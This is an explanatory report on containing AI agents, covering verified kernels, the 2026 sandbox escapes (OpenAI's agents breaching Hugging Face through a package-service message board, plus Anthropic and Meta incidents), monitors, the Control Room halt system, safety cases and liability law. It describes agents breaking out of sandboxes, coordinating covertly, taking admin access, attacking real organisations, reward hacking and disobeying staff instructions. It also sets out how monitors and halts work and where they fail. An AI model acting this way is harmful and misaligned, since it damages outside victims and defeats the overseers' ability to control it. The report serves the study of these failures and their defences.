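- The hardware has to behave as the mathematical model describes. Devices that can write directly to memory must be absent or well behaved. The proof also takes on trust about 340 lines of low-level code and 1,200 lines of start-up code.
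- The confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, explains that a kernel could close them by clearing traces of one program from the processor before starting the next, and by making each switch take a fixed time. The mainstream processors that researchers tested lacked some of the necessary instructions. An experimental processor now has them, but the proofs are unfinished.
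- The developer has to configure the system correctly. If the configuration gives a contained program a connection to another program, the kernel will provide it.
- People have to write a specification that captures what they want. Proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean", as Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, a page by the group behind seL4, puts it. According to Sison, the kernel's manual also leads programmers to expect behaviour that nobody has yet proved.

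A verified kernel would not have prevented the July 2026 escape from OpenAI's sandboxes, because the company had configured them to allow traffic to the package service. A keynote abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026) describes the general problem: "local correctness does not translate to system reliability".

### Verified isolation and proofs written by AI

Formal verification used to be too expensive for most software. The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Companies had little reason to spend that much on code they would soon have to change.

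Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has put verified isolation into a commercial product. Its Nitro Isolation Engine is a small program that controls access to the memory of each virtual machine on a server. Mulligan (2025) reports in *Nitro Isolation Engine* that the developers planned for verification from the start and had written about 260,000 lines of models and proofs by December 2025. AWS now uses the program on all its servers with Graviton5 processors. Saidi notes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proofs so far cover the core operations for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, and that they assume the compiler and hardware are correct.

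AI has reduced the labour even more sharply. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of code. The work took 102 days, which is little more than half a person-year even if both researchers worked every day. The comparison with seL4 is rough because the kernels and the proved properties differ, but the reduction is clearly large. The proof has 1.6 million lines, about 240 for each line of the kernel, and the work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6.

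The proof covers start-up code, low-level code and devices that write directly to memory, all of which are assumed to work correctly in the seL4 proof. It also covers a sandbox that can run any program, including one that nobody has examined. Such a program can print anything on the screen, but it cannot corrupt the kernel, and it can change files only through connections it inherits when it starts.

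Developers do not have to trust the AI that writes such a proof, because the checker rejects any invalid step. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) rely on this when they use AI to verify cryptographic code. In principle, a developer could ask an untrusted model to prove that its own container was secure. People would still have to read the theorem carefully, because the checker would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not have to inspect their proofs, but they were heavily involved in designing the specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

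AI has therefore made it practical to verify more software, including software that nobody designed to be verified. Verifying large systems is still a long way off, since Linux is thousands of times as long as xv6. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also have not proved that one program cannot leak data to another. seL4's developers have proved this for their system, except for leaks through timing.

Making proofs easier to produce helps most where people can state exactly what they require. "This program changes no files outside its folder" is a precise requirement, while "this program harms nobody" is not. The requirements for a package service fall between the two. Its developers could try to prove that it delivers only approved libraries and forwards nothing else, but someone would still have to decide which libraries to approve.

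## Escapes from training and test environments in 2026

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes through a package service of this kind and got into the production systems of Hugging Face. By the end of September OpenAI had disclosed another breach, and Anthropic and Meta had reported that their models had attacked real organisations during tests. Until then, most writing about how containment fails had been argument. In 2026 some systems got out through previously unknown software flaws, and others used a connection that somebody had left open. In the worst cases staff saw a warning and let the run continue.

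### The evaluation and its open connection

The July escape happened during ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran them without the filters and instructions it adds to its products. Two models took part in the attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI also sold to customers. The other was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and it did most of the damage.

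OpenAI had left the sandboxes connected to its internal package service, which could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, many of the sandboxes used the same login for the service. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart could therefore write data where other agents could read it, which Lampson called a storage channel.

### Ten weeks of warning signs

The trouble began in training on 8 May, two months before the attack, when an agent was working on a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent kept trying for a long time. It failed to reach the internet through the package service, but left a file there. Four days later, another agent needed a missing database file and left a note asking other agents to upload it. Others soon found such notes and added their own, using the package service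 as a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the service, partly by using information from the board.

In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. But the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know about the board or understand its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

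OpenAI's agents also wrote on a German wiki from 24 May. A moderator noticed the traffic in June and began deleting the pages, and the agents made backups. Visitors from OpenAI's network started browsing the site on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day, SiliconANGLE reports. OpenAI later said it had treated the episode as a research matter rather than a security one, as it had usually done with misalignment.

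The clearest warning came on 27 June, when a security tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. They were right, but the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The agents had gained administrator rights over the package service on 26 June and kept them for more than a week.

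Late on 4 July the agents sent the service so much traffic that it failed. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day, found signs of the takeover and took the service offline. Its staff revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they knew about and rebuilt the service, incidentally erasing the message board. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, agents had regained internet access, and later that day they had a new message board.

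### The attack on Hugging Face

About 1,200 agents used the new board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who examined part of the incident at OpenAI's offices, report these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

The agents guessed that Hugging Face might host material related to their tasks. On 10 July one of them found 14 working user credentials left exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. By the next day agents were running commands on Hugging Face's production servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. In all they ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials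 for the company's cloud accounts and messaging platform. In its forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder.

The attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Most had already obtained the right flag by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face partly because they had concluded, after reading the published paper and code for ExploitGym, that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this.

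Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that they were acting outside their task. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on the board. It treated the message as authorisation, though no person had given any.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, contacted the FBI and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator control of a research cluster. This set off an alert on 19 July. OpenAI connected the activity to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July and disclosed its role on 21 July.

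Besides Hugging Face, the agents broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used an account belonging to a customer of another service to store files. They also copied some private test data from Hugging Face to a public page. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or products, but it had to rebuild the compromised cluster and remove 22 administrator accounts that its models created.

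In the two months after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI acknowledged dozens of other incidents involving its agents, some of which affected government websites or leaked private images from ChatGPT users (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). One agent had entered an Australian medical services portal on 18 June while looking for figures on public spending on medicines. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax (*OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*). Australian authorities said that the agent had not seen any individual's personal data.

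### The causes OpenAI found

OpenAI traced much of the behaviour to training. In reinforcement learning, a grader that checks only the result will also reward cheating. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward. Another had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent took control of the underlying machine and changed the time there, which also earned a reward.

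OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the internal model and found that this sort of probing had become more common as training went on. The overall frequency of unauthorised messages between agents had stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. OpenAI believes these arose from training in which it had given agents a proper tool for working together.

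The choice of tasks made the incident worse. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of those may have no solution. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had already solved. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work, and it let some work far longer than its products allow.

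A different OpenAI model had already escaped its sandbox through persistence. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff asked a long-running model to improve a method for training small language models and to post the results only on the company's internal Slack. The public benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed those instructions instead, spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and published its work on GitHub.

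OpenAI quickly closed the post, but outsiders had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The company paused access to the model and restored it after adding safeguards. The post seems to have harmed no one, and it helped the benchmark's other participants. Still, the sandbox that had been adequate for earlier models was inadequate for this more persistent one.

OpenAI also had chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these evaluations. The company calculates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate, from late August, may be generous because OpenAI had been able to improve the monitors with knowledge of the attack. It also assumes that someone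 would have acted on the alert, which did not happen on 27 June.

In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, adding the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. If the result holds, it suggests that the models could follow the limits in that setup much better than they did in July, when OpenAI had left most of those limits out.

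Even a hundredfold reduction in attackers, from 700 to seven, might not be enough. Those seven could still share what they found, and a single agent started the main message board. A capability test also can't measure what a model is able to do if the model holds back.

### The breach of 20 September

OpenAI announced stronger isolation and monitoring on 18 August. A month later, an OpenAI agent in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues. It was not permitted to use the internet, but a supporting network service gave it indirect access. According to Doan's *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access*, the agent used this access to send at least 20 queries to another company's public chatbot, including "What is the capital of France".

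This time the monitor raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and someone stopped it by hand more than two hours later.

The researchers had assumed that agents could not reach the internet, and this affected how they read the evidence. When OpenAI looked back, it found other cases in which agents had contacted outside services by a similar route. Mediafax reports that reviewers had sometimes taken an agent's failure to get the information it requested as a sign that it had not got out, when its requests had already left the sandbox. The monitors had also rated some of these cases as less serious than OpenAI expected.

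The known harm was trivial compared with July's. OpenAI nevertheless abandoned that model's training and paused tool-use training for its most capable models.

### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

After OpenAI's July disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents involving six of those runs. All took place in exercises built by Irregular, the testing company whose misconfigured environment also led an OpenAI model to attack a real website. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

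- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. In four separate runs it took credentials, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised each time that the system was real but continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public site that programmers use. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to go further into that company's systems.
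- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

Anthropic could at first reach two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything. On 30 July, it concluded that these incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had reason to treat everything around them as simulated.

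In a follow-up assessment, Anthropic reports a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. The company also re-ran the models from various points in the original incidents and varied the evidence they saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real had little effect on Mythos 5's behavior, and only unmistakable evidence stopped it. The internal model, which had stopped by itself according to the July account, went on with the attack in most of the re-runs. Anthropic has changed its view and now thinks that its models were reckless and interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue.

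Opus 4.7 did better in the re-runs, attacking much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Newer models also did better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the figures imply for real systems.

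Meta disclosed a similar case in early August, a day after launching its first coding agent, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026). In a statement carried by Shepparton News, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access during an evaluation. The model then exploited a weakness in another company's service. Doan lists Google DeepMind among the developers whose models were involved in breaches, but does not describe what its models did.

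Three competing developers therefore had the same kind of accident with the same supplier. An outside tester can check a model independently, but a tester that several developers share is a common point of failure rather than an independent barrier for each of them, as OpenAI's shared package service was.

### Misbehaviour without an escape

An AI system can attack outsiders without escaping its environment. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, deliberately gives agents open internet access in some evaluations. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI had chosen not to block internet access in this case, so no barrier failed.

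*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents did something clearly against their users' intentions. METR collected them for a report covering February and March 2026. It drew 18 from its own evaluations and 24 from public documents, mostly Anthropic's, and companies supplied the other two anonymously. Many are cases of cheating on a task, so this widely cited total is not a count of escapes.

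METR's 44 cases can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave. METR chose the most interesting cases from its own tests, in which it had found more than 100 cheating solutions, and depended on companies to report the rest. Of the 44 cases, 25 involved some deception as well as overreach. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the record of what they had done, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it. A few months later, OpenAI was not running its monitors on ExploitGym.

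### Ordinary lapses or barriers that fall behind

The known escapes had different causes, and developers would need different remedies for each.

| Incident | How the system got out | What happened to the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Previously unknown flaws in the package service | Staff saw signs in late May and on 27 June, but the activity continued |
| OpenAI's long-running model | A weakness it found in its sandbox | OpenAI closed the post quickly, but others had already read it |
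| OpenAI's agent on 20 September | A gap in network restrictions | A reviewer responded in three minutes; the run continued for over two hours |
| Anthropic's four incidents | An internet connection left open by mistake | Nobody noticed until Anthropic reviewed old records |
| Meta's incident | An internet connection left open by mistake | Meta's statement mentions no earlier warning |

On one reading, these are familiar security lapses that developers can fix without a scientific advance. Someone could have found the open connections in Irregular's exercises by testing for them beforehand, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents. OpenAI could have given each sandbox its own login, extended its existing monitors to the evaluation and stopped the run on 27 June.

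Others think the barriers are not keeping up with the models' capabilities. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Transformer calls the Hugging Face breach "a textbook case of misalignment and loss of control". On this view, the package service was just the weakness the agents happened to find, and a stronger model would find another.

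The events of early July are much better evidence that barriers are falling behind than the open connections, which are poor evidence because using them took no skill. OpenAI's engineers had just investigated a takeover, blocked the routes they knew and rebuilt the service, but agents got through it again within about a day of the evaluations resuming. Repairing flaws one at a time was evidently too slow against thousands of agents that could look for new ones and share what they found.

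But OpenAI had repaired the package service without removing it. After 20 July it cut the service off from these sandboxes entirely, which closed that route even if the software had further flaws. September's breach went through a different supporting service. Developers can keep removing such services, and each removal makes the remaining boundary easier to check but takes something useful away from researchers. The escapes therefore show that OpenAI's research environments were not simple enough, not that a sufficiently simple barrier would fail.

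Ordinary lapses explain most of the 2026 incidents. People will keep leaving connections open and misjudging alerts, and the consequences have become more serious. A less capable model that found an open connection might have looked up an answer and stopped, but Claude Mythos 5 spread harmful software to 15 systems, and OpenAI's agents went from one server to several clusters in less than 13 hours. In September, OpenAI needed more than two hours to stop a single run, even though its monitor worked and a reviewer answered within three minutes.

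## Testing the boundary, stopping a run and paying for both

In July and September, OpenAI discovered holes in its barriers only after agents had used them. The company now has teams of its strongest models attack its training environment so it can find holes before agents use them. Security engineers call this kind of authorised attack red-teaming.

After the September breach, the attacking agents worked on isolated copies of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*. OpenAI gave them its code and configuration details, which a model trying to escape would normally have to work out for itself. It set them goals such as reaching an outside server or passing information between environments that should have been separate. The agents used hundreds of billions of tokens, the equivalent of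 more than a million novels. OpenAI then repaired the flaws they found in several layers of the barrier.

### What a search for flaws can show

In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, OpenAI says the agents found no way onto the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. Routes may still have existed that the agents missed, or that were hard to use or likely to set off an alarm.

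The agents also found fewer flaws as the tests went on, which could mean either that few flaws remained or that the agents had found most of the ones they could find. Comparing the results of two separate searches can help estimate how many remain. If one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, then the second team found half of the first team's flaws. It probably found about half of all the flaws too, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five remain.

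Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking some fish and counting how many of the marked ones turn up in the next catch. But the method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Flaws too hard for either team to find don't affect the estimate, however many there are.

OpenAI expects that a more capable model may find those flaws later. Developers can reduce this risk by testing the barrier with saved versions of the model they are training, as OpenAI recommends. The results still apply only to the environment as it was during the test, and researchers keep changing it. OpenAI has therefore reserved computing power for continuous attacks on the environment, and it considers the results when deciding whether training can proceed.

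A misaligned tester might also find a flaw and not report it. Developers could plant some flaws and check whether the testers report them, although a model that recognised the planted ones could report only those.

Outside reviewers provide a partial check. Diario TI, citing Reuters, reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes by 22 October.

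### From the first sign to the halt

If a barrier fails, the damage depends partly on how long the agents keep running. The developer has to detect the breach, alert its staff, decide whether the alarm is real and stop the run.

OpenAI's monitoring begins with classifiers, small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token. They pass suspicious cases to other models, which read the agent's reasoning and check its tool use. Investigating agents can then read the whole record and decide whether a person needs to see it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Most activity goes no further than the classifiers, so OpenAI can use the more expensive checks sparingly.

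When OpenAI replayed its records of the July incident through this system, the security team got an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. In August, OpenAI set a target of issuing alerts within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

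The last rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The warning of 27 June was correct, and under this rule the staff who let the evaluation go on after it would have had to show that it was false.

Even if everyone meets these targets, agents could keep working for an hour after the first sign of trouble. They could run for longer if the stop command fails, as the automatic stop did in September.

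OpenAI's answer to that failure is Control Room, a central system that it announced in November. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training run or an evaluation, and Control Room gives it an identification number.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
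3. The inference engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission to continue.
4. To stop the job, a researcher or a monitoring system tells Control Room to withdraw permission. The engine then refuses further requests from that job.

The inference engine briefly stores recent permissions so that it doesn't have to check every request. A job can therefore continue for up to 35 seconds after Control Room receives the instruction. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

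Control Room can stop a model without relying on the job's own code, which researchers often change and an agent might interfere with. If Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, the inference engines reject all requests. In November, OpenAI was still extending this rule beyond frontier research, according to The Insider's Russian news report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The company also checks for models running outside the system, because Control Room cannot stop those.

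The 35 seconds start only when Control Room receives the instruction, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out. They add about 1% to the hour that the August targets allow for an alert and a decision. OpenAI could therefore save much more time by speeding up detection and judgement than by eliminating the 35 seconds.

To see what these times could mean, imagine 1,000 agents that each take one action a second:

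| Time until the agents stop | Actions they take |
|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 35,000 |
| 30 minutes | 1.8 million |
| 1 hour | 3.6 million |
| 2.5 hours, roughly the delay in September | 9 million |

By Hugging Face's count, the July attack was much slower, averaging about one action every 12 seconds. At that rate, agents would take about three actions in 35 seconds and 730 in two and a half hours. But the number of actions is only a rough guide to the harm, because an agent can publish a password in one action. Halting the model also doesn't recover stolen data or stop programs the agents have already started on other computers.

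A monitor can save time by sending the stop command without waiting for a person. But if a developer runs 10,000 jobs a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000, it will interrupt ten harmless jobs every day. Researchers would then press for a less sensitive monitor, which would miss more real breaches. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not said how often Control Room has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms.

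### What a safety case must contain

Before starting a run, the developer has to decide whether the barriers, monitors and halt are good enough together. Other safety-critical industries make such decisions with a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, so that developers also have to explain why a system is safe enough to train. OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent.

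The company's September guidelines on such documents cover only reinforcement learning, and not the later use of a model by employees or customers. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes most of the technical requirements, and the blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, outlines the rules for approval. A safety case that followed the guidelines would cover:

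- **Alignment.** The developer explains how it avoids rewarding cheating and measures how often the model recognises tests. It sets limits beyond which training cannot continue.
- **Containment.** The developer reports attacks on the sandboxes, the network around them and every service that the model could touch, including the stored copy of the web.
- **Monitoring.** A live monitor misses very little, alerts someone on call and can pause the run automatically. The developer keeps records that neither people nor agents can alter.
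- **Responsibility.** Staff write down their objections, and the research lead, head of safety and chief scientist approve the run. The developer explains which risks remain and how it could return to an earlier version of the model.

OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star". Thezvi considers the guidelines a large improvement but doubts that following all of them would be enough for a sufficiently advanced system. Thezvi would also count an attempted escape as an incident even if a barrier stopped it. This is sensible, because a failed attempt can reveal as much about a model's alignment as a successful one, with much less harm to outsiders.

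A long safety case can still depend on one false assumption. Suppose a developer argues that:

1. Agents have no route to the internet.
2. If they find one anyway, the monitor will raise an alert within 15 minutes.
3. After an alert, the run will stop within a minute.
4. Agents will therefore have little time to do harm outside.

In September the first and third statements were false. The second was true, but the early alert didn't stop the agent. OpenAI could have tested the third statement beforehand by sending a false alarm during a harmless run and checking whether the run stopped.

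An assumption is more dangerous when several steps depend on it. This argument assumes that the monitor can see everything the agents do. If the agents can hide some actions, the monitor may never raise an alert, and the fast halt is useless without one. The evidence for the first statement also becomes weaker, because a test might miss an escape that left no visible record. The flaw that METR and Redwood found would have hidden hundreds of actions, so it could have undermined almost the whole argument.

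### What containment costs

OpenAI gave up training time, among other things, to strengthen its barriers. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had taken over part of its research infrastructure, it shut down the service in which models run code during training. It later restored the service with restrictions, and it stopped for two weeks all reinforcement learning on the newest models it intended to release. In a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models.

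Between the pauses, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards during development as well as at release for a model that reaches the Critical level. OpenAI moved Astra work to more secure environments from 7 August, and many jobs had to wait for the move.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that in the following week, the company's allocation of processors to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while its allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the decline. This implies that total use fell by only about 2%, so the company mainly lost time on its most advanced models rather than the use of its hardware. The figures also show that restricting one class of models can move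 work to others, whose barriers must then be strong enough for that work.

Monitoring is a continuing expense. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. If half of a company's computing goes to monitored use, monitoring adds about 10% to the total. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that, according to a spokesperson, OpenAI would not pass the cost directly to customers. The company therefore has to accept lower profits or spend less on something else, such as research.

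The cost of staff time is harder to estimate. Engineers have to move each job into a more secure environment, and researchers have to wait while they do this or work without tools they used before. In early August, an OpenAI representative said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

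A true air gap would cost much more. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit that develops standards for controlling AI, argued that it would mean moving research teams into the data centres. A company with data centres around the world would need researchers at each one. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* also reports that the anonymous OpenAI security engineer considers secure sandboxing a solvable problem, though harder than the public thinks. If the engineer is right, developers could get much of the protection of an air gap without moving their researchers.

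### Paying when rivals do not

Other developers have accepted some of these drawbacks. Anthropic has disabled live web access for its internal evaluations, according to TechCentral.ie. In August it cited its 186-page risk report and argued that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic later delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by six weeks for new frontier models. It said the decision was unrelated to any security incidents, according to InfoCom, so the delay is not clearly a result of containment.

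According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison on LessWrong, Anthropic promised something close to a safety case: it would identify the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. Google DeepMind said that when a model reached an alert threshold, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council would review and approve the response. Thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

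Until developers share a standard, a developer that contains its models carefully may lose ground to one that doesn't. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in all, a long time in a market where, in September, the company was preparing to release GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI scrapped that release because the model was too misaligned. thezvi argued that Anthropic was now able to hold back too, since it had the strongest models, but a company that was behind would find this harder.

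Containment also protects outsiders such as Hugging Face, and Diario TI reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents since July. A careful developer pays for the monitoring and the lost time, but much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people, so it has a reason to spend less on containment than the risk to everyone would justify. That reason is stronger if its rivals are spending little.

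OpenAI says that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Its 2025 framework already allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

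## Liability for harm done by an escaped system

Developers would have more reason to pay for containment if they also had to pay for escapes. Tort law, which lets people sue over harm that others have done them, could make developers pay without any rules specific to containment. Suppose a developer expects an escape to cost it $50 million in damages, and a better barrier would cut the chance of one from 10% to 2%. The developer should be willing to spend up to $4 million on the barrier, without a regulator telling it which one to buy. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung made the general point on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, that the prospect of court judgments or costly settlements can lead companies to adopt safer practices.

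How much a developer expects to pay depends on what a victim has to prove. Suppose a model under test escapes its sandbox, breaks into another company's servers and copies private data, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The victim could sue under negligence, strict liability, product liability or computer-misuse law, but would face difficulties with each.

### Negligence and the cost of a precaution

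A claimant in negligence normally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018).

The best-known test for a breach comes from a case about something that got loose. In 1944 a barge broke away from a pier in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore, and later sank. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L:

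B < P × L

OpenAI's staff had a correct warning on 27 June and let the evaluation continue. Suppose, using invented figures, that pausing to investigate would have cost $200,000 and removed a 5% chance of a $20 million break-in. A careful developer would then have paused, because the expected loss of $1 million was more than the cost of pausing.

The July case is unusually easy for a claimant because OpenAI has published a long account of what it could have done differently. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, expects most cases to be much harder. He points out in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that the claimant has to identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury, and that under current law, not building the system doesn't count as such a step. If a model escapes through a flaw that nobody knew about, the claimant may be unable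 to identify a step that does.

Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, proposes that when a model does something closely analogous to a crime or a deliberate wrong, courts should let the claimant put the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. A break-in would clearly qualify. The developer could still persuade the jury that it had been careful, but the claimant would no longer lose before reaching a jury for lack of an expert who could name the missing precaution.

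### Strict liability for things that escape

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm even if the defendant was not careless. In the classic English case, *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a Lancashire mill owner had a reservoir built, and the water burst through disused mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The courts held that anyone who brings onto their land something likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it in "at his peril".

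The rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*, a case about water escaping from a reservoir, may not cover an AI system that escapes from a sandbox. The rule protects neighbouring land, and English courts have kept it narrow by requiring an unusual use of the land and a foreseeable kind of damage. In *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1966), a virus had allegedly escaped from a laboratory and infected cattle nearby. The authorities closed the livestock markets, and auctioneers sued for their lost business. They failed under *Rylands* because the virus had not harmed any land of theirs, and in negligence because their loss was purely financial. A company that sued for the cost of investigating a breach and replacing its passwords might well fail for the same reasons. English courts are generally reluctant to impose strict liability. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*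 (2019) observes that they instead stretch the duty of care in negligence until liability is almost inevitable.

American courts have a doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. It covers unusual activities that are known to put people or property in serious physical danger even when everyone involved is careful. Weil argues that courts could treat training and deploying unpredictable, uncontrollable AI systems as such an activity.

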